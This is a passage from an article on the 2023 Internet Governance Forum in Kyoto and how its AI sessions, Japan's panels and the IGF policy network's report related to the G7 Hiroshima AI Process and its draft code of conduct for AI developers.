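# The 2023 Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto: generative AI and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

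## The forum and the G7 draft before October 2023

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, open to governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups. Its eighteenth meeting, the first in Japan, ran from 8 to 12 October 2023 in Kyoto. Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) was a major topic, partly because of Japan's role in the G7, a group of rich democracies. Japan held the G7 presidency that year and was leading the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's effort to agree on rules for organisations that build advanced AI. Less than three weeks after the forum closed, the G7 leaders welcomed a finished code of conduct in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

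Whether the people who gathered in Kyoto shaped the G7's rules or were mainly an audience for them depends in large part on how far the draft had got before they arrived.

### A forum without a vote

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments there could not agree on who should oversee the internet, but in the Tunis Agenda they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene "a new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics take part on an equal footing, whereas in a multilateral one, such as the UN General Assembly, only governments negotiate and decide.

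The Tunis Agenda gave the forum twelve tasks, most of which involve discussing policy, exchanging good practice, giving advice or publishing proceedings. The strongest allows participants to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Governments ruled out any oversight function, any role in running the internet day to day, and any binding force. They kept public policymaking on a separate track called "enhanced cooperation", where governments would work with one another and consult everyone else.

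Participants at the IGF don't vote on treaties, and companies are not bound by what they hear there. The forum's secretariat presents this as a strength in the Internet Governance Forum's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2023), arguing that the UN mandate gives the IGF "convening power" and the standing of a neutral space. The argument has some merit, since delegations are more likely to attend when they risk nothing by doing so. But without binding power, the forum could affect the G7's rules only by persuading officials in Kyoto, who would then have to raise what they had heard in the G7's own negotiations.

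In 2023 the IGF operated under a ten-year mandate that the UN General Assembly had renewed in 2015. In the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), member states made it a permanent UN forum and asked UN bodies to take its outcomes into account, while still describing it as a platform for discussion.

"AI and emerging technologies" was one of the Kyoto programme's eight themes, alongside internet fragmentation, cybersecurity, data governance, digital divides, global digital cooperation, human rights and sustainability. The organisers received over 800 session proposals, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Draft IGF 2023 Summary* (2023), and the final programme had 355 sessions of all kinds.

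The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 participation and programme statistics* (2023) lists 11,145 registrations, 6,279 badges collected in Kyoto, and over 3,000 online participants. The on-site figure is undisputed and was a record for the forum. In a foreword to the forum's *IGF 2023 Summary*, the UN under-secretary-general Li Junhua wrote that 11,145 people "actively participated", but the fact table a few pages later gives the same number as registrations. The table is almost certainly right, because the on-site and online counts add up to about 9,279, which is also the total in *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023), published by the host ministry, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

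The forum's participants were a far broader group than the one that had been drafting the G7's AI rules. By the Internet Governance Forum's count, 37% of participants came from the private sector, 24% from civil society, 16% from governments and 14% from the technical community. About 47% came from developing countries. Only 8% came from Africa, well down from the year before, when Ethiopia hosted the forum.

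### How the G7 settled on "interoperability"

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G7 cannot legislate. When its leaders or ministers issue a text, they make a political promise, and it is up to each government to keep it through its own laws and policies.

The G7 had been discussing AI since 2016. In their declaration of 30 April 2023, G7 ministers recalled that this discussion had helped lead to the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. In 2020 the G7 had supported the launch of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body that runs practical projects. By 2023 one member, the EU, was negotiating a binding law, the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI outright and puts legal duties on "high-risk" ones. Japan and the United States were still relying on soft law,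 meaning guidance without legal force.

The fullest account of how the G7 handled this split comes from Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who chaired its working group on AI. He gave it in Kyoto on 8 October, while opening a session on the benefits of generative AI. The transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023), consists of raw captions and needs some care, because the captioner typed "software" where Iida evidently said "soft law". (Read literally, Japan spent the spring urging a "software based approach" on Europe.)

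Iida said his aim at the start of the year was to keep the whole group heading in the same policy direction. Japan therefore encouraged its European colleagues to accept the importance of an open environment for innovation, based on soft law. He argued that they could do so because, by their own explanation, most AI systems would remain unregulated even under the AI Act. The Europeans, who were debating a binding framework at home, were not persuaded, and Iida recalled that the group had trouble finding a "landing point" that suited both sides.

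So Japan changed the goal from agreeing on the type of rule to agreeing on "interoperability" between members' different systems. In engineering, the word means that separately built machines can work together. In regulation, it means that countries keep their own rules but make them transparent and compatible enough for a company active in several countries to predict what each will require. Shared technical standards are one way to do this, since a developer could then test a system once and show the results to more than one regulator.

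This is one negotiator's account, given months later to a sympathetic audience, but the texts support it. In April the ministers stressed interoperability between frameworks and conceded that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". They also endorsed an "open and enabling environment" for AI. That wording seems to favour Japan, but the Europeans gave up little by repeating it because the ministers credited the same idea to the existing OECD principles. Three weeks later the leaders added that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks", a phrase missing from the AI paragraphs of the April declaration, which suggests that the wording had, if anything, moved towards Europe.

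The compromise also limited what could come next. The G7 members had just agreed to differ over binding law, so they were not going to produce a binding code six months later, whatever anyone said in Kyoto.

### Generative AI arrives late

Generative AI was hardly part of this first argument. Iida said it came up "all of a sudden", probably in March or even April, too late for the ministers to deal with it properly at their meeting on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, a city north-west of Tokyo. The declaration is consistent with this account, since only one of its ten paragraphs on AI concerns generative AI, and in it the ministers mostly planned further discussions. The meeting also produced five principles for governing new technologies in general, which a Yomiuri report carried by The Washington Post listed as the rule of law, human rights, due process, democracy and making use of opportunities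 for innovation.

In the April declaration, the G7 ministers also called the IGF the leading multistakeholder forum for internet policy and promised to help make the Kyoto meeting a success. Their one concrete plan for the forum was to present a report, which they would compile beforehand, on existing practices against online disinformation. They announced no such plan for AI rules.

The leaders discussed generative AI at their summit in Hiroshima on 19 to 21 May 2023, over a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. They agreed that ministers should discuss it promptly and report back within the year, according to *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) from Japan's Cabinet Office. In their communiqué of 20 May, the leaders told the ministers to set up "the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group". Its topics could include governance, copyright and other intellectual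 property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The passage was a short part of a long document, and Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023) led with the call for standards instead.

The leaders wanted the process to be "inclusive", but they named the OECD and GPAI as partners. They looked forward to multistakeholder dialogue on digital issues, including internet governance, and mentioned an OECD forum on technology as the venue. The IGF does not appear in that paragraph.

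### The ten elements of September

From June the working group met online dozens of times, by Iida's count. Over the summer the OECD secretariat drafted a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, with input from the group. On 7 September the digital ministers held a video conference to review progress. It lasted an hour, and only the OECD and GPAI attended besides the G7 and the EU, according to the host ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023).

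The outcome was the G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023, the most developed public version of the G7's plans before Kyoto. The ministers promised guiding principles, meaning short high-level statements of what AI organisations should do, and a code of conduct that would build on them for developers of advanced AI. They then listed ten things that the principles for developers could include:

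1. Take safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system.
2. Try to find and reduce vulnerabilities after release.
3. Report publicly what a model can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
4. Work towards responsible sharing of information among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Draw up and disclose plans for managing risk, including privacy and AI governance policies.
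6. Invest in strong security, against insiders as well as cyberattacks.
7. Develop and use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, environmental and safety risks, and to investment in mitigation.
9. Give priority to building advanced AI for the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
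10. Advance international technical standards and align with them.

The ten principles are loose. Under several of them, developers need only make an effort or give something priority. None sets a threshold that a developer could be shown to have missed, and the ministers named nobody to check compliance. Copyright, which the leaders had raised in May, is not among the ten, but the ministers undertook to keep considering it. They also included the spring compromise, which lets each jurisdiction apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture.

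Melinda Claybaugh, a privacy policy director at Meta, told Iida's session that Meta, Microsoft and other companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July. One was to invest in research on solutions to societal challenges, which is close to the ninth element of the G7 draft. This overlap suggests that the draft drew on ideas already circulating among governments and large developers, though it doesn't prove that the G7 copied the American list.

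According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Iida said the working group chose to start with developers because it saw the development stage as the most urgent priority. He said that companies that build services on top of a model, organisations that deploy it and people who use it also carry responsibility, but that principles for them would follow in the second half of the work. The ministers had set a year-end target for that wider framework.

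The G7 had also promised to consult. The September statement refers several times to outreach, mentions academia, civil society, government and industry, and singles out emerging and developing economies as places where the principles should be adopted. It does not mention the Kyoto forum, then a month away. The draft was still open when the forum began. Iida said that the working group was still discussing the ten elements and filling in their content, so a good suggestion could in principle have changed the detail. It looked much harder to change the larger choices, which were to make the code voluntary, to start with developers, and to use the ten headings already made public.

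### Why seven countries wanted a bigger room

Iida acknowledged that the G7's size was a weakness. "G7 is a small group in the world," he told the session in October, adding that everyone in the working group recognised the need to talk to partners outside it. He described the session as one of the very first steps in doing so, although there had already been four months of meetings and a ministerial statement.

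A wider audience has practical value because developers sell across borders and a voluntary code gains force only as more governments and companies decide to follow it. The Japanese press also reported a geopolitical motive. *AI rules to reflect various opinions* (2023), a Jiji Press story published by Arab News, attributed Japan's wish to include developing countries, companies, researchers and civil society to "a strong sense of crisis over the division on the internet". It described China and Russia as tightening state control over the internet, and Japan, the United States and Europe as calling for a free and open one.

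The link between that worry and the AI rules is Jiji's interpretation. Communications minister Junji Suzuki, whom the agency quoted, spoke only of "moves that could lead to a division" and named no country. But the G7 leaders had written something similar in May, opposing internet fragmentation and saying they would "counter the influence of authoritarian approaches". Their ministers usually offered cooperation to "like-minded" partners. The IGF does not limit participation in this way, and China is second, after Japan, in its list of where most of the on-site participants in Kyoto came from.

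## Japan's speeches and consultation sessions in Kyoto

Before the G7 ministers published their ten elements, Japan was already planning to use this wider audience. The Cabinet Office's *広島AIプロセスの今後の進め方* (2023), a one-page schedule for the Hiroshima AI Process, set aside 9 October for a high-level meeting in Kyoto, where officials would explain the process and hear from countries outside the G7, international organisations, industry, academia and civil society. These groups' views would feed into a ministerial meeting at the end of the year. The host ministry added a smaller session on 8 October, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida spoke in Kyoto on the 9th.

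### The session of 8 October

Iida moderated the ministry's 90-minute session, which began at 5 p.m. The panel included representatives of three companies (Meta, Microsoft and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks), officials from Indonesia and Brazil, a World Bank specialist, and Amrita Choudhury, who represented an Indian civil society group and sat on the committee that plans the IGF's programme. On the IGF website, the ministry promised to introduce the G7 discussions and exchange views on what people expected of them.

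Iida steered the conversation towards benefits. He explained that the purpose of discussing risks was to make the best use of the technology, because people are uncomfortable using something they know has unaddressed dangers. This is a reasonable argument for safety rules, but his focus on benefits also meant that he asked the three companies about their products rather than about the rules he was drafting for them.

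Claybaugh described Llama 2, a Meta language model that anyone could download and build on, and a grant competition for using it in education and environmental work. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks described a model built from about 2,000 measurable attributes of the human body, which can estimate, for instance, the average blood pressure of a 65-year-old man. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, talked about a chatbot used in a farming village near New Delhi. Farmers ask it about pensions or scholarships in their own language, and it finds the answer in English-language government material and translates it for them. Choudhury, who spoke next, corrected her slightly, saying that Indian government websites are already available in two or three languages, though not for every step of a transaction.

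The speakers from developing countries were more interested in whether such systems would work for their populations. Choudhury warned that medical AI trained on people in one region may fail on people in another. Luciano Mazza de Andrade, of Brazil's foreign ministry, made a similar point about models trained mainly on English text, and saw open models as the way for local innovators to enter the field. Neither asked the G7 for a binding law. Choudhury preferred guidelines to strict rules, which she thought might hold back small firms in emerging economies. Her view on this was close to Japan's.

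She was blunter about the G7 itself. According to the forum's captions, she said it was good that the Hiroshima discussions were opening up, because they remained "an exclusive club of seven countries" while power was shifting elsewhere. Iida replied that the group had never tried to be exclusive and was "always looking outward". Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank defended the group on more practical grounds, saying that seven countries already find it hard to agree on AI and a larger group would find it harder.

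The session was a first step in outside dialogue, but it barely covered the draft, and nobody on the panel went through the ten elements. Choudhury's call for training in developing countries got the most concrete reply of any proposal. Iida said Japan already ran study tours with the World Bank for officials from Asia and Africa, and suggested that companies such as Meta and Microsoft could join a wider version.

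Near the end, Crampton argued that joint efforts by governments, companies and civil society go best when everyone has come to solve one specific problem. Her example was the Christchurch Call, in which these groups worked together after a terrorist in New Zealand streamed his attack online. The session ran out of time before anyone in the audience had spoken.

### Kishida's two speeches

Kishida gave two speeches in the same hall on the morning of 9 October, with only a short break between them, so they are easy to mistake for one. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan published a separate translation of each, both under the main title *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023).

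Kishida's opening address was about the internet and did not mention AI. He called the internet a foundation of democratic society and said that a "free and unfragmented Internet" was essential for development, health and security. He acknowledged disinformation, cyberattacks and cybercrime, and said that people with different perspectives could reduce these risks by working together. He also promoted "Data Free Flow with Trust", Japan's policy of letting data move across borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. He promised that Japan would continue to support multistakeholder governance of the internet.

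The AI panel followed, and Kishida opened it with a keynote that made the case for the Hiroshima AI Process. He compared the importance of generative AI to that of the internet and expected it to speed up the discovery of drugs and medical treatments. His government would fund computing services, foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build applications), and the use of AI in medicine and smaller companies through an economic package due by the end of the month. The news site Nordot led its report with this pledge.

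Kishida then described one risk, disinformation, including sophisticated fake images. His main example of a remedy was provenance technology, which lets readers check who originated a piece of information. He wanted to balance promoting AI with regulating it, and presented the G7 process as the way to do so. Because generative AI crosses borders, he said, the process would use the forum to gather "a wide range of views" from government, academia, civil society and the private sector. He said that by listening to people outside the G7, Japan would lead the creation of international rules that could benefit the whole world, including the Global South.

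Kishida's timetable made that promise harder to keep. He wanted guiding principles for all AI actors by the end of the year, but the principles and code for developers had to be ready for an online G7 summit that autumn. In the Cabinet Office's schedule, Kyoto was meant to inform the year-end meeting. Officials therefore had a couple of months to use what they heard on 9 October in the wider principles, but only weeks to use it in the developers' code, which the panel had come to discuss.

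Two more keynotes followed. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who runs the Philippine news site Rappler, gave the morning's most critical speech about technology companies. She called social media people's "first human contact with AI" and argued that its design rewards lies, particularly those that provoke fear, anger and hate. She presented a ten-point plan, backed by Nobel laureates and civil society groups, to end surveillance for profit, remove bias from code and support journalism. She did not comment on the G7 draft.

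Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, deputy head of the OECD, endorsed the code but asked whether the world also needed "hard rules about the design of AI systems". "We are here under the auspices of G7 presidency," he told the UN forum, according to the captions in the IGF's *Opening Session* (2023). After his speech, an announcer said that Prime Minister Kishida could not stay, and Kishida left before the panel discussion began.

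### Ten questions about the draft

Junji Suzuki, the communications minister, stayed for the panel and briefed it on the draft. He summarised the September elements in three points (reducing risk, disclosing information, and research and investment) and asked the panellists for their "frank opinions".

Suzuki also said that developers should take care over the data they feed into advanced systems, which was not among September's ten elements. The moderator, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, mentioned "data input control measures" in one of her questions. Ten days later, *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023), a Yomiuri story carried by Asia News Network, described an eleven-item draft that included protection for copyright and personal information in training data. The ministry's list from December combines data inputs, personal data and intellectual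 property in the eleventh principle. The G7 had almost certainly added this item before the panel began, rather than in response to it.

Ema put ten questions to eight people. From industry came Kent Walker of Google and Nick Clegg of Meta, each his company's president of global affairs. The governments outside the G7 sent Mazza, Denise Wong of Singapore's media and communications regulator, and Nezar Patria, an Indonesian vice-minister. Doreen Bogdan-Martin headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Vint Cerf and Jun Murai of Keio University, both internet pioneers, completed the panel. (The captions also place Kishida there, as minister of internal affairs, but that was Suzuki's post and Kishida had gone.)

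| Subject of Ema's question | Elements of the September draft | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' models, their benefits and risks | Background | Walker, Clegg |
| Risks before and after release | 1 and 2 | Nezar, Mazza |
| Transparency reports, information sharing and governance policies | 3, 4 and 5 | Cerf, Wong |
| Security, watermarking and data inputs | 6 and 7, plus the new item | Walker, Murai |
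| Climate, health, education and other priorities | 9 | Bogdan-Martin, Nezar, Murai |
| The next few years and trustworthy AI | None in particular | Clegg, Cerf |
| Monitoring whether developers follow the code | None | Murai, Cerf |
| The Global South | None in particular | Bogdan-Martin |
| Involving more stakeholders | None | Nezar, Mazza, Wong |
| The next stage of the Hiroshima process | None | Walker, Clegg |

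Ema's early questions followed the September draft so closely that they read like a consultation paper. Every heading in the draft had its own question except research on risks (element 8) and technical standards (element 10). The question on monitoring went further than the draft did.

### What the panellists proposed

Several answers on transparency were specific enough for a drafter to use. Cerf wanted developers to disclose where their training material came from and how they had applied it, and to warn users about the conditions in which a system misbehaves. He also praised the European Union for grading applications by risk, the approach of its AI Act, so that medical advice gets more scrutiny than entertainment.

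Wong proposed a "shared responsibility framework", in which policymakers and industry would write down who must do what at each stage of a model's life. Developers would publish standardised information on how they built and tested a model, what kinds of data they used, how well it performed, and whether they would train on users' inputs. Companies that build on the model could then assess their own risks. Her proposal addresses a weakness in a code that covers only developers, because a hospital or bank that adapts someone else's model cannot judge it without the developer's information.

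Walker answered the question on security and watermarking mostly by describing Google's own products. Its security framework was meant to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) where necessary while keeping models open where possible. Its SynthID tool marks images at the pixel level, so the mark survives rotation or recolouring. Google had also begun to require disclosure of misleading AI content in election advertisements. Walker conceded that "something can be authenticated and still false", so readers still have to judge whether to believe a picture even when a watermark shows where it came from.

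Clegg mainly argued for open models. Without them, he said, only a few institutions with enough money, chips and data would control the technology. Open models were also Meta's commercial strategy, as he made clear by citing some 30 million uses of its language model. He wanted governments and companies to focus more on near-term problems and less on "the theoretical tomorrow" of autonomous AI. His priority was a common standard for detecting AI-generated images before the 2024 elections. He said labels would have to stay with content as it moved between platforms, and that much of this content would be made partly by people and partly by machines. He also doubted that a model's risk depended only on its size. This matters for any code that applies to "advanced" systems, because it needs a way to identify them.

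Walker stressed that there was a hard trade-off between security and openness, while Clegg pressed for as much openness as possible. Ema's format had each panellist answer a set question and then hand over to the next, so the two did not debate the point.

Monitoring got less attention than it deserved. Murai thought developers should assess themselves, an independent third party should also take part, and governments should pay for research and education. Cerf said assessment faced a more basic problem because nobody had a good general measure of whether a language model had answered well. He suggested starting with high-risk uses and making safety the most important measure for them. Neither said who should appoint the third party or what should happen to a company that failed the assessment.

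Mazza wanted the G7 to change what it counted as a risk. He said that a few companies in a few countries, mostly G7 members, had developed the large language models, and that AI could greatly widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Engineers already accept "safety by design", which means building safety in from the start, and he proposed that AI should also be "inclusive by design". This meant training models to reflect local circumstances and helping domestic firms build applications, since he thought it unrealistic for most countries to have their own OpenAI.

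Bogdan-Martin came closest to proposing amendments. Because 2.6 billion people were still offline, she asked the G7 to write universal connectivity into the principles and code, perhaps with company commitments on skills and the gender gap. She also wanted technical standards, which she called "point 10" after their number in the September list, treated as a precondition for implementing the guidelines. Like Mazza, she wanted a larger role for the UN.

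### How far this was a consultation

The panel included governments from outside the G7 but tilted clearly toward Google and Meta. The official summary by the IGF (2023) lists Cerf as a vice-president of Google, although he spoke as chair of the forum's Leadership Panel. Counting him, Google and Meta employees gave nine of the 21 answers, while the three governments from outside the G7 gave seven. Ema offered Walker and Clegg five minutes each for their opening answers, and Nezar and Cerf three minutes each.

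No civil society organisation had a seat on the panel, even though the Cabinet Office had listed civil society among the groups it wanted to hear from. Ressa was the closest to a civil society representative, but she gave her keynote before Suzuki presented the draft. At the closing ceremony three days later, a Brazilian representative, Teresinha Alves Brito, complained of inadequate diversity and unequal representation of stakeholders, according to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *IGF 2023 concludes its work in Kyoto* (2023). She was talking about the whole forum, but her complaint fits the AI panel reasonably well.

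The audience was in an even weaker position, because its members could have read the ten elements from September but not the newer draft, which Japan had not published. The draft was still unpublished on 12 October, the forum's last day, when Table.Media's *G7 ministers agree on guidelines for generative AI* (2023) reported that the news service Contexte had obtained a copy. The panel's captions contain no questions or objections from the audience.

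According to the Yomiuri story, G7 representatives, including Suzuki for Japan, reached basic agreement on the eleven items at an informal meeting in Kyoto the same day, 9 October. The ministry's December slides confirm the meeting but describe the result more modestly, as agreement on a draft of the principles for public comment. Neither account gives the time of the meeting. If it took place after the panel, which was due to end at one o'clock, the representatives had the rest of the day to take account of what Suzuki had heard. They could have changed a phrase in that time, but seven governments and the EU could hardly have negotiated a new commitment on connectivity or independent audits.

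In his closing remarks, Suzuki cautiously promised that Japan would "aim to reflect" the panel's opinions in the Hiroshima AI Process, and thanked civil society among the contributors. He set no deadline and did not offer to explain which proposals the G7 accepted or rejected. He was more definite about practical projects, announcing a new centre of AI expertise under GPAI. He said that governments of the Global South had expressed hopes for such projects at the previous day's session.

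On 13 October, the day after the forum closed, the European Commission published *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) with a survey that gave people outside the Kyoto session one week to comment on the text. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (2023), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, objected that the principles might be insufficient when AI systems harm people, because victims could not use them to complain to a regulator or go to court. Nobody on the Kyoto panel had raised this objection with Suzuki. It concerns the voluntary nature of the code, which Ema had not asked about.

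Japanese officials have since described the occasion in different ways. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported on 18 October 2023 that the panel had "widely communicated" the Hiroshima process to the world and that the panellists had expressed their support. It accurately listed them as coming from governments, industry, international organisations and academia, without mentioning civil society. The notice for the IGF's *High-level review of AI governance* (2024), a session that Iida helped lead, described Kyoto as a "multi-stakeholder consultation on the Hiroshima AI Process".

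The ministry's first description is closer to what happened on stage. Walker, Nezar, Mazza and Wong all praised the process or Japan's openness, but the panellists had little chance to discuss one another's objections to the draft.

Iida's retrospective on the forum, *IGF京都2023を終えて* (2024), does not mention the Hiroshima process. He called Kyoto a great success because on-site attendance exceeded a target of 5,000 and because, ahead of the UN's 2025 review of the IGF's future, it helped Japan show that a multistakeholder forum could work.

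## What the forum's participants produced on AI: the policy network's report, the main session and the Kyoto Messages

Japan ran the AI panel and chose its questions, but the forum's participants also had their own AI project. At the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, they had suggested a standing group to review how existing AI principles worked in practice. The IGF launched this group, the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI), in May 2023, the same month the G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process. The PNAI published its first report, *Strengthening multistakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023), in time for Kyoto.

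### A report that anyone could help write

PNAI's meetings and mailing lists were open to everyone. In its first five months, it held seven online meetings, which drew an average of about 60 people, according to the Internet Governance Forum. Members chose three subjects (how different countries' AI rules could work together, gender and race, and the environment), heard from invited experts, and split into teams to write the chapters.

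The Internet Governance Forum's *PNAI Policy Brief 2024* puts the whole effort at six months, but the writing took much less time. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Meeting IV Summary Report* (2023) shows that the organisers were still encouraging the teams to start in mid-July. The full draft went online on 19 September, and the public had until the 27th to comment, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Consultation* (2023). Nine days is short for a document of this length, though the European Commission allowed only a week for the far shorter G7 draft.

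At the July meeting, the network also heard from Nobuhisa Nishigata, an official at Japan's communications ministry who had joined PNAI to connect it with the host country. He told members about the G7's April declaration and its plan to promote interoperability, and they asked him how to define that term and whether the world needed an oversight body for AI. Three OECD employees helped write the chapter on interoperability while their organisation was supporting the G7's talks. Amrita Choudhury, one of PNAI's two facilitators, later spoke at Iida's session in Kyoto.

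The network had access to the G7 while officials were still preparing the ten elements, but it had no text to offer them. Its draft appeared 12 days after the ministers published theirs.

PNAI wanted to look at AI from the perspective of the Global South, because the vast majority of existing AI frameworks were written by or for richer countries. PNAI's report pointed out that poorer countries supply much of what AI depends on, including minerals, data and the workers who label that data. It also acknowledged that travel costs, bad connections and the priority given to English keep many people from participating fully in the IGF. At the closing ceremony, Brazil's representative made a similar complaint about unequal representation. The forum paid travel support to only 125 people from developing countries, about 2% of the on-site attendance.

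### A wider meaning for interoperability

PNAI agreed with the G7 that countries need not adopt identical rules, but its definition of interoperability has three parts:

- the tools, measures and mechanisms that guide how people develop AI;
- the interactions between governments, companies, civil society and other groups;
- agreed ways for them to communicate and cooperate.

The drafters considered all three necessary, so two governments with compatible laws would not meet the definition if they had excluded everyone else. The definition is more democratic than the G7's but harder to use, since it is unclear how to measure the quality of "interactions and interconnections". PNAI reached it by consensus among the chapter's writers, not through a systematic survey. The definition also makes the IGF's own way of working part of the word's meaning.

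The drafters also warned that regulators may use the same word for different things, a practical problem that compatible laws do not solve. The EU and the United States had already promised to work on shared definitions of terms such as "bias" and "trustworthy".

The drafters compared international initiatives and found that they agreed on principles but not on how to regulate or how large a role to give industry. Regions were also at very different stages. China had rules in force and was calling for an international agreement on AI ethics, while most Caribbean countries were still concentrating on data protection. The drafters thought joint research and self-regulatory codes looked more feasible for Asian countries than hard law, a position close to Japan's. But they warned against letting companies dominate the writing or enforcement of rules, since regulators could end up serving the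 industry they oversee.

Their eight recommendations were to:

1. Agree on which problems need a global response, with a focus on those that people have already observed in practice.
2. Encourage public and private investment in research on safer, fairer and more accountable AI.
3. Strengthen cooperation between lawmakers and regulators, and keep AI laws in line with human rights.
4. Support regional multistakeholder initiatives and link them globally, at different speeds if necessary.
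5. Train people so that they can take a meaningful part in AI governance.
6. Reduce the gaps between regions by sharing practices that others can adapt.
7. Monitor progress towards national, regional and global goals.
8. Uphold and strengthen the IGF, including PNAI.

Most of this is advice to governments and international bodies, so little of it could have gone straight into a code for developers. The first recommendation also gives low priority to dangers that nobody has yet seen, such as an advanced system escaping human control. When the drafters warned of an "out-of-control race", they meant competition in developing and governing AI.

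### Where the network wanted legal duties

The chapter on gender and race is much further from the G7's approach. It calls for compulsory human rights assessments of potentially risky AI applications and regular audits for bias. It says that governments should be legally required to assess AI's impact and collect data on racial discrimination, and that "a voluntary approach is not sufficient". It also calls for deadlines for gender targets in national AI policies, seats for affected communities on corporate and oversight committees, and explanations of automated decisions.

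Drawing on a 2019 article by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence reported error rates of 35% for Black women and 1% for white men in systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. An audit that reported only the average error could easily miss this gap, so the network wanted developers to consider race and gender together.

Their strongest example was Brazil's Emergency Aid programme during the Covid-19 pandemic. People applied through an app, and an algorithm compared their details with government databases before granting or refusing the money, without human involvement. The databases were often out of date, so many people whose circumstances had recently changed did not get help they needed. Applicants had no administrative way to challenge a refusal, so most could only go to court, and the state could offer the poorest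 only limited legal assistance. Yet the system got money to a large part of the population faster than officials could have done by hand.

This example supports the demand for legal duties fairly well. Much of the harm came from outdated government records and the lack of an appeal, and a developer's voluntary report on its model would not have fixed either. The chapter is less convincing where it traces today's racial bias to systems built in the 1970s, since modern models get most of their biases from their training data.

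The environment team wrote about a "just twin transition", meaning a shift to a green and digital economy that also benefits poorer countries. It wanted mandatory monitoring and reporting of the environmental impact of AI and data operations, and it wanted data centres to use renewable energy and handle electronic waste better. In the September draft, the G7 asked developers only to prioritise research on environmental risks.

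This team also took up Data Free Flow with Trust, the Japanese policy that Kishida promoted in his opening address, but asked for a "decolonial informed approach" to it. This meant fair access to valuable data and a fair share of the benefits, especially for communities whose resources have historically been exploited.

The team used two case studies. In southern Malawi, researchers applied machine learning to household data to predict where people would go short of food, so that aid could reach them. Location and families' own assessments of their welfare were the best predictors. The team warned, however, that small farms would need expensive infrastructure to benefit from AI and could become dependent on the firms that supplied it. The second case, two Indian apps that send earthquake and marine warnings, is weaker because the team explained very little about what AI adds to them.

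### The network's session and the G7

PNAI met on the morning of 11 October to discuss how to put the recommendations into action. G7 representatives had agreed on their own draft two days earlier. *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Internet Governance Forum's account of the session, was written with the help of an automated reporting tool, so it is more reliable for the subjects discussed than for anyone's exact words.

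Nishigata, who was on the panel, apparently suggested that PNAI's report could inform the G7's work by adding perspectives from the Global South, including on how each region might put interoperability into practice. This was more specific than Suzuki's promise to "aim to reflect" the panellists' opinions, because it concerned a written document. The account mentions no commitment to adopt any particular recommendation.

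Other speakers went beyond the report:

- Owen Larter of Microsoft proposed a middle way on open models, in which developers would make AI widely available without releasing sensitive model weights.
- Xing Li of Tsinghua University thought AI governance could learn from the internet, where separate organisations look after technical standards and the assignment of names and numbers.
- Sarayu Natarajan of the Aapti Institute was concerned that workers in the Global South label data using categories chosen by Western companies.
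- José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, of the Brazilian research group LAPIN, suggested that developing countries could press their interests through BRICS and the G20, two groups in which they have seats.

The session's calls to action exist in two versions. In the short one, due within two hours of the session's end, PNAI called for more fairness, accountability and transparency in "global governance frameworks". In the fuller report, due by 26 October, PNAI changed this to "AI governance frameworks, including the G7 Hiroshima Process". That deadline fell only four days before the G7 published its code, so the request had a better chance of influencing the wider principles due at the end of the year.

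The other call was for a global education initiative on AI, open to children as well as adults. PNAI continued after Kyoto and planned a policy brief for late 2024 that would build on the report.

### A binding agreement that did not reach the takeaways

The forum's main session on AI took place on the afternoon of 10 October. Its organisers had set an ambitious agenda for a forum that cannot bind anyone. They wrote in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a "binding agreement" would do more to protect rights and reduce AI's risks, and that enforceable laws would hold people accountable. They then asked how the IGF could act as an intermediary in creating a global framework and help equip the organisations that would monitor compliance.

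The five speakers were James Hairston, OpenAI's head of international policy; Seth Center, the US State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology; Thobekile Matimbe, a human rights lawyer from Zimbabwe who worked for the Paradigm Initiative; Clara Neppel of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers; and Arisa Ema, who had moderated Japan's panel the day before. According to the forum's captions, a moderator proposed grounding the discussion in international human rights.

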